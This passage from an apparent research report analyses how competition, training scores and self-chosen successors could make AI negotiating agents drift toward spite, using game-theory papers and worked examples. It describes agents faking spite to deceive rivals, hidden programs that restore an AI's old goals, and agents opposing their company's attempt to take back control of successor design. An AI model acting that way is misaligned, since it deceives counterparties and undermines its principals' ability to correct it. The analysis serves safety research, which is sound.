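If spite is profitable only when rivals believe in it, a company might do better by faking it. Suppose the first company's agent is selfish but convinces its rival that its spite weight is −1/3. The rival cuts its booking to 3.6, and the agent books 4.2, the most profitable response. The company earns 17.64, more than the 17.28 it would earn with a truly spiteful agent. If many companies did this, rivals would have less reason to cut their bookings when an agent looked spiteful.

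*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) lets the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each agent has a level of sophistication, and higher levels reduce its fitness more. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If the deception succeeds, the deceiver sees the other's preferences perfectly and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. If it fails, or if the two have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

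Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable, even when deception is this powerful. The reason is again the handshake, in which agents of equal sophistication recognize each other. Newcomers that cooperate among themselves can therefore displace a population that wastes resources.

Whether an efficient outcome is stable depends on how much agents must give up to exploit it. Heller and Mohlin's theorem covers games with a finite list of actions, but the cluster illustrates the idea. If both agents book 3 units, an agent that secretly books 4.5 gains 2.25. Suppose the sophistication needed for this deception lowers its payoff by 0.5 per meeting. If the deception works one time in five, the agent loses 2.5 for each success, which is more than it gains, so honest cooperation survives. If it works one time in four, the agent loses only 2 for each success,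 and cooperation breaks down. No other outcome is stable either, so the population then has no stable outcome to settle on.

The agents that keep cooperation stable in Heller and Mohlin's proof cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate and prefer to punish everyone else, for example by flooding a market or insisting on the whole surplus in a negotiation. As with vengefulness, nobody would see this preference for punishment while everyone cooperated.

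Heller and Mohlin stress that their results depend heavily on the assumption that agents see each other's preferences perfectly when there is no deception. Two equally capable AI systems might be unable to read each other, and then the handshake would fail.

### Rivals that ignore what they see

An agent can know that its rival is spiteful without adjusting to it. Suppose the second company's agent always books 4 units, whomever it faces. Against an agent with a weight of −1/3, it earns 13.33, while a selfish agent that adjusted would earn 12.96. The spiteful agent's company earns 15.56, the same as when its spite is hidden.

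DiGiovanni and colleagues add agents with fixed actions to Possajennikov's model and find that spite and altruism are no longer uniquely stable. A population that always books 4 can also persist. Neither this population nor one of agents with a weight of −1/3 is evolutionarily stable in the full sense, because some newcomers do equally well and can spread by chance. In the −1/3 population, for instance, an agent that always books 4.5 earns the same 13.5 as everyone else.

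Agents that always book 4.5 can undermine spite. A selfish agent earns 14.06 against one of them but only 12.96 against a spiteful agent. Once fixed-booking agents make up about half of the population, selfish agents earn more than 13.5 on average and can start to spread.

DiGiovanni and colleagues then subtract a small penalty from the payoff of any agent that works out its best response to each opponent, but not from one that always does the same thing. However small the penalty is, the only stable agent in a single game is now the one that always plays the selfish equilibrium. In the cluster, that agent books 4 and its company earns 16, so the penalty removes the losses from spite. It also removes the gains from altruism, so when the two drug companies work together on their treatment, each earns 64 instead of 67.5.

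Most agents face more than one kind of game, though, and a booking of 4 makes no sense in a patent negotiation. An agent that relies on fixed rules has to learn a separate one for each kind of negotiation and recognize when to use it, while an agent with a single spite weight can work out what to do in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each separate rule. An adaptive agent incurs this penalty once, for its weight, plus a penalty for reasoning.

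They tested the idea in simulations with populations of 10 agents and two versions of Bester and Güth's game, which differed in κ. In each of 30 rounds, every agent had a low probability of switching to a random strategy, and otherwise adopted the best response to an agent drawn at random from the population. Reasoning cost 0.00001, and each rule cost 0.001 or 0.002 in most runs, compared with a payoff of about 0.25 from a game with κ close to zero.

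Spite and altruism came back when agents split their time equally between two games. If one game had a κ near zero, the weight took the sign of the other game's κ, provided that κ was clearly negative or positive. If the other κ was between −0.1 and 0.1, agents stayed roughly selfish or used a single fixed action. When one game had a κ of −0.5 and the other 0.5, agents became somewhat altruistic.

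DiGiovanni and colleagues paired a strongly competitive game (κ = −0.75) with a mildly cooperative one (κ = 0.05). Agents became spiteful in general even when the competitive game took up only a small part of their time, and their spite hardly changed once that share passed about a tenth. The same happened in reverse when the strong effect was positive. An AI agent with the same values in all its work might therefore become spiteful because of a few highly competitive interactions, and stay spiteful in negotiations where this doesn't help its principal.

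These simulations show which values emerge if rules carry a large enough penalty, but not whether rules would carry one that large in practice. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for a rule at about the lowest level at which the population almost always ended up with adaptive agents. They concede that a penalty at least 100 times that for reasoning might seem unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops its ability to reason once, whereas it must keep learning and selecting the right rule for each situation. When they varied the penalty with κ at −0.5 and 0.5, rules with no penalty usually led to selfish play, and intermediate penalties made the population swing between selfish adaptive agents and fixed rules.

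It is unclear how well this describes AI. A general-purpose language model can already reason about many kinds of negotiation, so a company may find it cheaper to adjust the model's temperament than to write a rule for each kind. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that AI training often penalizes complexity, and suggest that agents trained together could acquire spite or altruism if their tasks resemble the games in the researchers' model.

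Complexity penalties can also stop the secret handshake from spreading. A newcomer that earns 4.5 with one opponent and 3 with another has to tell them apart and choose between equilibria, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that it bears a larger penalty than either a fixed or an adaptive agent. While such newcomers are rare, they seldom meet each other and can't make up for the extra penalty. However, the proof covers only a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium in a single game. DiGiovanni and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that something similar holds across many games, the setting in which spite can evolve in their model.

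Even if they are right, the protection depends on newcomers being rare. In a spiteful population in the cluster, newcomers gain an average of 4.5 times their share of the population from meeting each other. If the handshake otherwise leaves them 0.1 per meeting worse off than the spiteful agents, newcomers do better once they exceed about 2.2% of the population. In nature, a mutation usually starts with one individual, but an AI company could release thousands of identical agents on the same day.

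### Choosing partners

In all of these models, chance or circumstance decides who meets whom, but Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners. In their model, a set of pairings is stable if each pair has an agreement that both partners want to keep, and no two agents would both rather leave their partners for each other. The agreement can include a coin toss to decide who gets the better role.

Neither selfish agents nor agents that care only about the total payoff reliably do well. Wang and Wu describe a game in which two agents can earn 10 between them if one takes 2 and the other 8. Selfish agents can't keep to this arrangement, because the one due to get 2 would rather do something else, and they end up with 3 each. Agents that care only about the total can keep to it, and they average 5 each if the 8 is assigned at random. But they don't mind who gets the 8, so a greedier partner can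 take it every time.

Two kinds of agent avoid both problems and earn at least as much as any competitor in every game. The first, which Wang and Wu call "morally constrained selfish", cares about its own payoff, but only in outcomes that maximize the pair's total. If its share is too small, it finds another agent of the same kind, and the two split the total equally on average. The second, "parochial efficient", wants to maximize the pair's total when its partner is of its own kind and gets no satisfaction from dealing with anyone else.

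Hawks can do very badly when others are free to avoid them. In another of Wang and Wu's examples, one kind of agent takes the same action whatever its partner does, and a selfish agent paired with it gets a payoff of at most 2. Two selfish agents that toss a coin for the better role average 3, so they pair with each other and leave the inflexible agents to pair with one another.

The same thing would happen in the $100 split. A flexible agent gets $20 from an agent that insists on $80 and $50 from another flexible agent. If it can tell them apart and choose freely, it picks the flexible one, so the stubborn agents are left with one another and get nothing. In the cluster, selfish agents would likewise pair up and earn 16, while the spiteful ones would earn 13.5. Visible hawkishness helps an agent when a rival has to deal with it, but hurts it when the rival can choose another partner.

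The more an agent would lose by walking away, the more its partner can demand. If a flexible agent would lose $10 by looking for another partner, it will accept any share above $40, so a stubborn agent can demand almost $60. In the patent case, the company can't find another owner of the patent it needs. Being able to choose partners also doesn't protect agents from the attacks in the online marketplace, because an attacker doesn't need its victim's consent. Shunning would therefore restrain hawks most among interchangeable suppliers and least where one company controls something essential.

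Hidden values weaken this restraint. Wang and Wu also consider agents that see only labels, which may not fully reveal a potential partner's values. Morally constrained selfish agents can then get stuck with a poor share. They would like to leave and find each other, but an agent with the same label and different values might accept the invitation and spoil the deal. This risk doesn't deter parochial efficient agents, since they get nothing from outsiders anyway, and they still do at least as well as any other kind.

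A parochial agent would be awkward to deal with in a negotiation that neither side could avoid, because under Wang and Wu's definition it is indifferent between all outcomes with an outsider. It would have no reason to prefer a good patent deal to a deadlock. It isn't spiteful, because it doesn't want the outsider to lose, but its principal could still lose the deal.

Wang and Wu assume that agents lose nothing by searching for or changing partners, which favours whoever is being exploited. Laboratory research gives their general picture some support. They cite experiments going back to 1999 that commonly found more cooperation when people could choose their partners, because choice let like-minded people come together.

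### How much of an AI system's values can others see?

Miller and colleagues suggested that AI systems might reveal their values by showing each other their code. Software is in principle easier to inspect than a person's character, but a company negotiating with another company's agent in 2026 has three main sources of information, and each leaves out a lot.

The first is what developers publish, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each developer wants its models to behave. A rival can read these documents, but training may not have achieved what they describe. They also cover a model's behavior in general, and a company using the model can add private instructions for a particular negotiation, so two agents built on the same model could have very different minimum prices.

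The second is the system itself. If an agent follows a short program that rejects any deal under $10 million, a rival can read the program and find the rule. A large language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numerical weights, and there is no established way to read a complete set of values from them. Hardware that certifies which software is running could assure a rival that a company hadn't secretly swapped its agent for another, but it wouldn't reveal what the agent values.

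Specialists can sometimes uncover a model's hidden goal, but their access to the model matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. A business rival would usually have the same limited access as the fourth team.

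The remaining way to learn a rival's values is to observe its behaviour. DiGiovanni and colleagues justify their assumption that preferences are visible partly by citing theoretical work on repeated games, where players who update their beliefs rationally can, under certain conditions, learn to predict each other correctly. They acknowledge that players often have reason to send misleading signals, as when a selfish agent refuses early offers to get better ones later.

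If a rival's agent runs on a commercially available model, a company can buy access to the same model and hold thousands of practice negotiations with it, which it could not do with a rival's human negotiator. These would show the model's general tendencies, but not how the rival's private instructions change them. The model might also behave differently if it recognized the negotiations as tests.

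The crudest hawkish values are therefore the easiest to prove. To show a rival that its agent is spiteful, a company would have to convince the rival that a disposition spread across billions of weights is real and will last. To show that the agent is intransigent, the company could place the language model inside an ordinary program that blocks any deal below a minimum, and let the rival inspect the program. The same method could show that the agent will always accept an equal split.

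## How competition spreads hawkish values through a population

The second premise of the drift argument is that companies, or the agents themselves, will keep adopting hawkish values. A company may be able to prove that its agent is stubborn, but agents become more hawkish over time only if this premise also holds. An agent might modify itself, a builder might choose a harsher design, or training might keep whatever scored best. Only self-modification requires an agent that understands what it stands to gain.

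### Who has to see the advantage

Miller and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that change themselves, and describe how such changes could spread. If everyone knew of a spell that forced its caster to tell the truth, anyone who entered a business negotiation without casting it would look dishonest, even if nobody would have thought so before the spell existed. Similarly, once AGIs can visibly adopt a dislike of lying, one that doesn't will lose some of the trust it had. But Miller and colleagues point out that an agent might secretly install a program that later restores its old goals. Because others would worry about this, the agent would gain less by changing.

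When a builder chooses an agent's values, the agent doesn't need to understand why. The drug company in the patent case only had to learn, by reasoning or by trial and error, that a tougher agent got better terms. It can also count the deals it loses and soften the agent if it loses too many.

Training can produce the same result without anyone intending it. A developer might test a thousand variants in simulated negotiations, keep the ten with the highest scores and never ask why they did well. If spite helped them, the next thousand variants will be based on spiteful agents. Whether spite helps depends on how the developer calculates the score.

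### Four ways training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which an AI system could acquire a spiteful objective during training.

Spite can act as a commitment device. In the shared computing cluster, a selfish rival cut its booking when it saw that the other agent was spiteful. Spite works this way only if the other agents in training recognize it and respond to it.

Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, when an agent scores well by harming others whether or not they react. For example, if a developer keeps only the highest-scoring agent in each group, an agent can win either by raising its own score or by lowering the others' scores. Macé and colleagues add that training on many zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, could have a similar effect.

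An AI system might learn spite by imitating people who often retaliate when they gain nothing by it, since one way to match their behaviour is to value retaliation for its own sake. Examples from people who aren't spiteful can also mislead it. Human negotiators frequently overestimate how far their interests conflict, so they may fight over things that both sides could have had.

The remaining possibility is faulty generalization, in which a system learns something that worked in training and applies it where it doesn't belong. This could create spite by itself or strengthen a slight existing tendency toward it. Macé and colleagues suggest a parallel in humans, who may have evolved a desire for revenge because it deterred attacks, but who sometimes take revenge far out of proportion to the offence.

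An agent could become spiteful without any competition, through human examples or faulty generalization. These might explain why the first agent in a line is harsh, but not why its successors would be harsher. Human examples are also more likely to teach vengefulness than general ill will, since Macé and colleagues think that an unconditional wish to harm others is rare in people and that a wish to punish wrongdoing is ubiquitous. The drift argument therefore depends mostly on spite as a commitment or as a proxy for reward.

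Macé and colleagues are unsure how likely any of this is. They don't know how often developers will use training that rewards spite, and they say neural networks might never learn goals that refer to other agents' preferences, even after long training in games where interests partly conflict.

### Scoring agents against one another

Scoring agents by how far they beat their opponents creates the strongest pressure toward spite, because an agent can profit from being spiteful even if nobody notices. The cluster shows how. Each unit of capacity is worth 12 minus the total booked (κ = −1 and m = 12 in Bester and Güth's game). If an agent books a units and its rival b, the agent's margin of victory is

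(a − b)(12 − a − b) = (12a − a²) − (12b − b²).

The agent controls only the term 12a − a², which is largest when a is 6, whatever the rival does. If a developer selects agents by their margin, both agents will end up booking 6 units. A unit is then worth nothing, so both companies earn zero.

These agents behave like the earlier ones with a spite weight of −1, although nobody chose that weight for them.

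Suppose one agent books 6 while its unsuspecting rival still books 4. The first agent's earnings fall from 16 to 12, and the rival's fall from 16 to 8. A developer who selects agents by earnings would discard the first agent, but one who selects by margin would keep it because it earned 4 more than its rival. Hidden spite still lowers a company's earnings, as the previous section found, but a developer who selects by margin doesn't discard an agent for that.

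The losses don't stop the process either. Once both agents book 6, an agent that went back to 4 would earn 8 instead of nothing, but its rival would earn 12, so the developer would reject the only agent that had made both companies better off. The third premise of the drift argument also holds under this scoring, because the score is the same whether each company earns 16 or zero.

A score can also be partly relative. According to *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz proposed a model in 2003 because the standard one ruled out spite. In their model, selection acts on the difference between two players' payoffs. They also considered intermediate cases, in which only a fraction of the opponent's payoff is subtracted. If that fraction were one half, agents in the cluster would book 4.8 units and each company would earn 11.52, well below the 16 it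 earns when only its own payoff counts.

Agents trained this way might learn to book 6 units out of habit, without wanting the rival to lose. A developer could test for this by raising m to 20, which makes capacity worth more. An agent acting out of habit would still book 6, while one that cared about its margin over the rival would book 10. Training on many different games makes an agent more likely to care about the margin, because a single goal then replaces a long list of habits.

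### When there are few competitors

A small population can create the same pressure even if no one chooses a relative score. The economist Mark Schaffer showed how to analyse this in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988), which extended evolutionary stability to finite populations. A strategy spreads if the agent using it does better than the average of the others, and in a small population an agent can noticeably lower that average by harming a single opponent. With four agents, for example, lowering one opponent's payoff by 3 units lowers the average of the other three by 1. In a population of n, an agent therefore maximises its advantage over that average by acting as though it put a weight of −1/(n − 1) on its opponent's payoff.

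*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's criterion to a choice between settling and fighting. Players are paired at random, and each pair is offered a random division of a prize. If they fight, each spends resources to improve its chance of winning. Two equally strong players who care only about their own payoffs would each spend a quarter of the prize and win half the time. Fighting would therefore gain each of them a quarter of the prize on average, so each accepts any share of at least 25%. In a small population of n players, the stable rule is to reject any share below n/(4(n − 1)).

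The following table gives this threshold together with the stable outcome in the cluster when agents can't see one another's values.

| Number of competitors | Weight on opponent's payoff | Units each agent books | Each company's earnings | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −1/3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 33% |
| 10 | −1/9 | 4.15 | 15.3 | 28% |
| 100 | −1/99 | 4.01 | 15.9 | 25% |

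In a population of four, a player offered 30 out of 100 refuses and fights. Each side spends about 33 on the fight, so each ends up with about 17 on average. The player gets 13 units less than if it had accepted, but its opponent gets 53 less, which lowers the average payoff of the other three players by about 18. Stronger players also demand more. A player twice as strong as its opponent rejects an equal split in a population of four, although it would accept one if it cared only about its own payoff.

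In Konrad and Morath's account, a decision rule can spread because governments imitate others that did better. Companies might choose AI agents in the same way, but the outcome depends on whether they compare their earnings with a competitor's or with their own past earnings. Suppose one company's agent books 6 and the other's books 4, so the first company earns 12 and the second earns 8. Spite spreads if the second company copies the first for earning more, but if the first company notices that it used to earn 16, it goes back to its old agent.

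The leader might have a good reason to ignore the loss. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) suggests that when some competitors will go bankrupt, short-term survival can matter more than short-term profit. If the second company needed 10 per period to stay open, earning 8 would put it out of business. The first company could then book 6 units alone and earn 36. A selfish agent that planned ahead would do this too, so an aggressive agent that survives such a contest isn't necessarily spiteful.

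Imitation can spread spite in larger groups if agents compare themselves only with those they meet. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, agents choose whom to visit, and everyone prefers to visit sociable agents. Two sociable agents get 1 each when they meet. Suppose a spiteful visitor gets 0.6 and leaves its host with nothing. A host with only one other partner, who is sociable, averages 0.5 per meeting, so it sees the visitor doing better and may copy it. A host with five other sociable partners averages 0.83 and has no reason to copy it. Free choice of partners isolated the hawks in Wang and Wu's model, but in this model a host can't turn a visitor away.

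### Prizes for the highest rank

Tournaments for AI agents usually reward rank. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argues that this encourages spite even when the organizers are looking for cooperative strategies. He imagines a tournament in which players occasionally get a chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, without being detected or losing any points themselves. A player whose prize depended on its own points would have no reason to do this. If the prize depended on rank, the player would always do it, and would even give up a few points for the chance, because the opponent might drop below it in the standings.

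As in Schaffer's analysis, the incentive weakens as the number of entrants grows, because a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognize each other, their matches are effectively zero-sum no matter how many others enter. A market with hundreds of AI agents and two leading developers could work the same way.

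Oesterheld guesses that the problem has been fairly small in past tournaments, most of which used simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma with few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. He expects more of these in complex games. Prizes for only the top few places also encourage gambling. An entrant with a 10% chance of scoring 100 and a 90% chance of scoring zero averages 10 points, but it could win a prize that an entrant that reliably scores 90 would miss.

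### When falling behind is fatal

Miller and colleagues argue that competition could eventually make AGIs abandon almost everything they originally cared about. They call an environment hyper-competitive if it meets four conditions:

1. Many AGIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An AGI that is even slightly less competitive than its nearby peers will die.
3. No AGI has better technology than the others.
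4. They have no agreement to compete less fiercely.

In one example, each AGI plays a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma every day with a randomly chosen partner. Two AGIs can reliably agree to cooperate only if each shows, through its values, that it will cooperate if the other does. Let p be the share of an AGI's utility function devoted to influencing other agents, which leaves 1 − p for its original goals. An AGI with a higher p gets more resources.

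If every AGI has a p of 0.5 but there are only enough resources for 70% of them, one that moves to 0.51 is safe. The others have to match it or risk dying, and then 0.52 becomes the safe choice. This continues until p is close to one and the AGIs have almost nothing left of their original goals. They are no safer than when they started, since there are still only enough resources for 70% of them.

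Miller and colleagues describe a grim example that one of them uses on the first day of a game theory course. Lord Voldemort offers to free 70% of a starving city's people from the need to eat, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to the point of death, because if the survivors were much better off than the dead, some of the dead would have mutilated themselves more to be chosen. Miller and colleagues compare this to firms in perfect competition, which compete away all their profits.

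Voldemort's offer rewards rank, and so does the second condition. Without that condition, an agent that chose its own p would usually choose a much lower one. Suppose an agent gets 50 + 100p units of resources and spends a share of 1 − p on its original goal of making paperclips. It spends 50 units on paperclips at p = 0, about 56 at p = 0.25, which is the maximum, and only 14 at p = 0.9. An agent that wants paperclips therefore chooses p = 0.25 unless it needs more than 75 units to survive.

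Blind selection continues past that point. If agents with more resources make more copies of themselves, those with p close to one will outnumber the rest even if none of the others die. An agent that understands its situation can slow this process because it won't give up more of its goal than it has to.

### Whether competition favours aggression

The argument about p doesn't imply that the values that spread will be hawkish. In Miller and colleagues' daily game, agents gain by showing that they can be trusted to cooperate. Miller and colleagues give the example of choosing between two allies, Bill and Cindy, and say Cindy is the better choice if not betraying friends makes up 51% of her values and 50% of Bill's. But agents also gain by visibly wanting revenge even when it would hurt them, because this deters blackmailers. Competition might therefore produce agents that are loyal to allies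 and vengeful towards enemies.

Even if trustworthiness prevailed, the original principals could still lose. An AGI with a p of 0.99 might keep every promise it made to other AGIs while giving only 1% of its concern to what its principal wanted. The argument therefore better supports the claim that competition erodes goals than the claim that it makes agents harsher.

Complete honesty may not win out either. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will destroy a weak castle, leave a strong one alone, and raid only the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AGI known to be incapable of lying will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals weakness. If an AGI loses 10 when its castle is destroyed and 2 when its fields are raided, the honest AGI loses 5 on average, while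 a known liar is always raided and loses 2.

Competition may also leave more than one set of values in the population. Miller and colleagues note that aggressive agents do best against passive ones and worst against each other, so the two kinds could coexist, as they did in the $100 split.

The AGIs might also agree to limit p. Each would be tempted to cheat, but cheating would be easier to detect than in many such agreements, because values influence others only when others can see them. An AGI could still reveal a change to one neighbour and hide it from everyone else. Miller and colleagues are uncertain whether such agreements would last. They assume, as their fourth condition, that the AGIs don't coordinate.

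Competition could also favour milder agents if copies of the same agent often meet. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) describes models in which a rare type has some probability r of meeting its own kind. When values are hidden, selection in these models favours agents that give weight r to what they would earn if their opponent acted as they do. In the cluster, such agents book 12/(3 + r) units. If half of a new agent's meetings were with copies of itself, the stable booking would be about 3.4 and each company would earn about 17.6, more than two selfish agents earn. A developer that supplied agents to both sides of many negotiations would have a similar reason to avoid making them stubborn, because its customers would lose whenever two of its agents deadlocked.

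### Wild animals and domestic ones

A broader argument is that competition will make AI systems selfish whatever games they play. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of successors. AI agents can easily meet these conditions, since developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and keep those that sell.

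Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may count as natural selection in this minimal sense, but they compare it to domestication, in which people decide which animals to breed and often prefer docile ones. By this analogy, a competitive market needn't produce selfish machines. Both authors agree with Hendrycks that AI systems might become selfish if they reproduced without human control. Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that three biologists and AI scholars have since published a warning about "Evolvable AI" that disputes the more optimistic view, and that he has exchanged replies with them.

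The analogy with domestication gives more reassurance that AI systems won't turn on their owners than that they won't be harsh with one another. People have bred docile animals such as sheep, but they have also bred guard dogs and fighting cocks for aggression. The drug company in the patent case wants an agent that obeys it and refuses its rival's offers, and it can select for both traits.

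## How the changes build up over successive generations

The fourth premise of the drift argument, that changes accumulate across successors, is most plausible when agents help choose their successors. An agent that does so will judge the candidates by its own values, which may no longer be the values its principal started with. By contrast, a company that selects its agents for both obedience and toughness still judges each new agent by what it brings in.

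### From wanting paperclips to hating them

Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To form an alliance they can trust, both change their goals to value the two products equally, and each expects more of its original favourite as a result. They then meet a more powerful machine that likes thumbtacks and detests paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal, and they agree, so the machine that originally wanted only paperclips now wants to rid the universe of them.

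An example with invented numbers shows why the machine agreed. Without the alliance there would be 100 million paperclips and 100 million thumbtacks, and with it 150 million of each. War with the third machine would leave 60 million of each, while giving in would produce 400 million thumbtacks and no paperclips. War is worth 60 under both the original goal and the half-and-half goal, but giving in is worth nothing under the original and 200 under the half-and-half goal. The machine approved both changes, but it judged the second by the half-and-half goal instead of its original one.

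A successor with strange values can still serve the original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It visibly changes itself so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips. The amount an agent's values have changed is therefore a poor guide to its first principal's loss.

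### A safeguard and its price

Miller and colleagues suggest how the paperclip maximizer could have protected itself. When it changes its goal from U₁ to U₂, it also gives itself an intense dislike of any later change that would be worse by the standard of U₁. If it then moves to U₃, it adds the same protection for U₂. It will then accept a change only if the change is an improvement by every goal it has ever had. Under this rule, the maximizer would have refused the third machine's demand and gone to war, and 60 million paperclips would have survived.

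Because of such provisions, Miller and colleagues think a paperclip maximizer facing competition would probably never reduce the weight it puts on paperclips to zero. An AI might still drop a goal for reasons unrelated to bargaining. For example, a machine built to get as many souls as possible into heaven might work out that there is no heaven.

The safeguard can make new values less credible. When the machine writes the rule, it still wants only paperclips, so it would like its successor to be able to drop the thumbtacks once the alliance has served its purpose. Miller and colleagues note that it might therefore restrict how firmly later versions can protect their own goals. An ally who suspects this will trust the successor's interest in thumbtacks less, because the next change could easily erase it.

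A stubborn agent faces the same problem. Suppose the drug company's agent prefers deadlock to any deal under $10 million, but the company's original goal of making money can override that preference. The rival offers $9 million and waits. Without a deal the company gets only $2 million, so it would serve the original goal to soften the agent, and the rival knows this. A safeguard that also requires changes to be acceptable under the agent's current goal makes the stubbornness credible again, but the agent will then never approve a successor that would sign for $9 million, even if every rival has stopped giving in.

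Agents that can rewrite themselves also benefit less from a good reputation. Miller and colleagues point out that such an agent could break a promise and then change its values so that others would believe it next time. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, and others have less reason to rely on its record.

### Hidden reversion

An agent whose goals others can read might really change those goals but hide a program that later restores the old ones. The changed agent wouldn't want its old goals back, so the program would have to work without its consent.

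Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about this worry. A paperclip maximizer has come to care about its programmers and then about humanity, because it feared that people would otherwise turn it off. Once it is powerful enough to do as it likes, it searches itself for a program that its earlier self might have planted to change it back. It remembers that it was not intelligent enough to plant one, but it can't rule out that the memory is false. It briefly considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk of reverting is too low to justify that.

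Miller and colleagues expect many kinds of AGI to look for ways to prove that a change in their values is real, and to take precautions against being changed back. These precautions use up resources, which makes any such change less attractive. This slows drift, whether the values are kind or harsh.

### Ten generations in the computing cluster

The paperclip example shows that agents can lose their original goal through steps they approve of, but it doesn't show that they will become steadily harsher. The shared computing cluster gives one reason they might. The calculation below is this report's own extension of the published game (with κ = −1 and m = 12) and has not been peer reviewed.

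When companies chose their agents by earnings, the spite weight settled at −1/3. Suppose instead that each agent chooses the weight of its replacement and judges the result by its own values, which are its company's earnings plus α times the rival's. Both companies start with selfish agents and redesign them at the same time, so the two agents in a generation always have the same weight.

Let α be the weight of the current agents, β the weight of their successors and a the number of units that each successor books. The current agent has picked the best β when it would not want its successor to book any more or less. One extra unit has two effects:

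- **Before the rival reacts**, the extra unit changes the company's earnings by 12 − 3a and the rival's by −a. The successor, whose weight is β, books up to the point where these cancel out by its own values, so 12 − 3a = βa. The current agent multiplies the rival's loss by α instead of β, so it values the unit at βa − αa.
- **The rival then cuts its booking** by (1 + β)/2 units. Each unit it gives up adds a to the company's earnings and changes the rival's own earnings by −βa. The current agent values each of these units at a − αβa.

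At the best β these effects add up to zero. Dividing by a gives

β − α + (1 + β)(1 − αβ)/2 = 0.

For selfish agents, α is zero and the solution is β = −1/3, the same as when companies choose. Setting α to −1/3 then gives the next generation's weight, and so on.

| Generation | Spite weight | Units each agent books | Each company's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
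| 2 | −0.53 | 4.85 | 11.1 |
| 3 | −0.64 | 5.10 | 9.2 |
| 4 | −0.72 | 5.26 | 7.8 |
| 10 | −0.88 | 5.67 | 3.7 |

The weight keeps moving toward −1, where the agents would fill the cluster and earn nothing, but each step is smaller than the last.

Suppose the rival's successor has a weight of −0.53. If the company's successor keeps the current agent's weight of −0.33, the company earns 11.65 and the rival earns 13.35. If it also moves to −0.53, both earn 11.12. The company would reject this change because it loses 0.53. The current agent approves of it because the rival loses 2.22, and the agent counts a third of that loss, or 0.74, as a gain. A weight of −0.7 would be too harsh even for the current agent, because the rival's extra losses would not make up for the company's.

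If the companies made every choice themselves, α would be zero each time and the formula would always give −1/3. Competition between the companies therefore explains only the first step. The later steps happen because agents that have already changed are doing the judging.

This also affects whether a company can gain by softening its agent alone. At a weight of −1/3, neither company can. At −0.72, a company that took back the choice of agent could pick one with a weight of about −0.09 and earn about 10.5 instead of 7.8, even if its rival changed nothing. Its current agent would oppose the switch because the rival's earnings would rise to about 16.5.

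Starting with kind agents doesn't help for long. In principle, agents with a weight of exactly 1 would choose successors like themselves, and DiGiovanni and colleagues note that two such agents reach the best outcome available to a matched pair. But agents with a weight of 0.9 would choose successors with a weight of 0.48, and the next two generations would have weights of −0.02 and −0.34.

The direction of change depends on the game, as it did for a single generation. In the joint work on the combined treatment, where κ is 0.5, the same method gives weights of 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 0.86 over successive generations. Each company's earnings rise from 64 to 67.5, 70.5 and then 71.7, approaching the 72 that full cooperation would bring.

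### What the calculation takes for granted

Values drift only if the agents can see each other's values. If they couldn't, a successor's spite would not make its rival cut back, so each agent would want a successor with its own values. Drift would stop, but earlier changes would remain. Possajennikov found that only selfishness is stable when values are hidden, but in his model earnings decide which values spread. If agents picked their own successors instead, a spiteful agent would pick a spiteful one.

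The calculation also assumes that both companies' agents change together. Drift can happen without this assumption, and can be faster. Suppose the second company always keeps a selfish agent while the first company's agents choose their own successors. Their weight goes from 0 to −1, −3 and −7, and the first company earns 16, 18, 16 and 11.5. An agent with a weight of −3 will give up nearly three units to reduce the rival's earnings by one.

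Nothing from outside limits the process either. No principal steps in and no company goes broke, though both companies would fail in the third generation if each needed earnings of 10 to stay open. The agents can't choose their partners, so they can't leave for another cluster.

Finally, each agent looks only one generation ahead. This matters because the agents dislike where the process leads. An agent with a weight of −1/3 values the first generation's outcome at 9, the second's at 7.4 and the third's at 6.1. If two such agents looked further ahead and could trust each other to keep an agreement, they would have reason to agree to stop the process.

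### Chains of managers

Foresight alone may not be enough to stop the drift. In *Limit theorems for recursive delegation equilibria*, Koray and Sertel (2022) study two firms in a simple market. Each owner can delegate to a manager, who can delegate to another, and the last manager in each chain competes by choosing how much to produce. If delegating costs nothing, each owner has an incentive to lengthen its chain. As the chains grow, total output rises toward the socially efficient level. In a standard market of this kind, the price at that level only just covers costs, so the owners' profits shrink toward zero.

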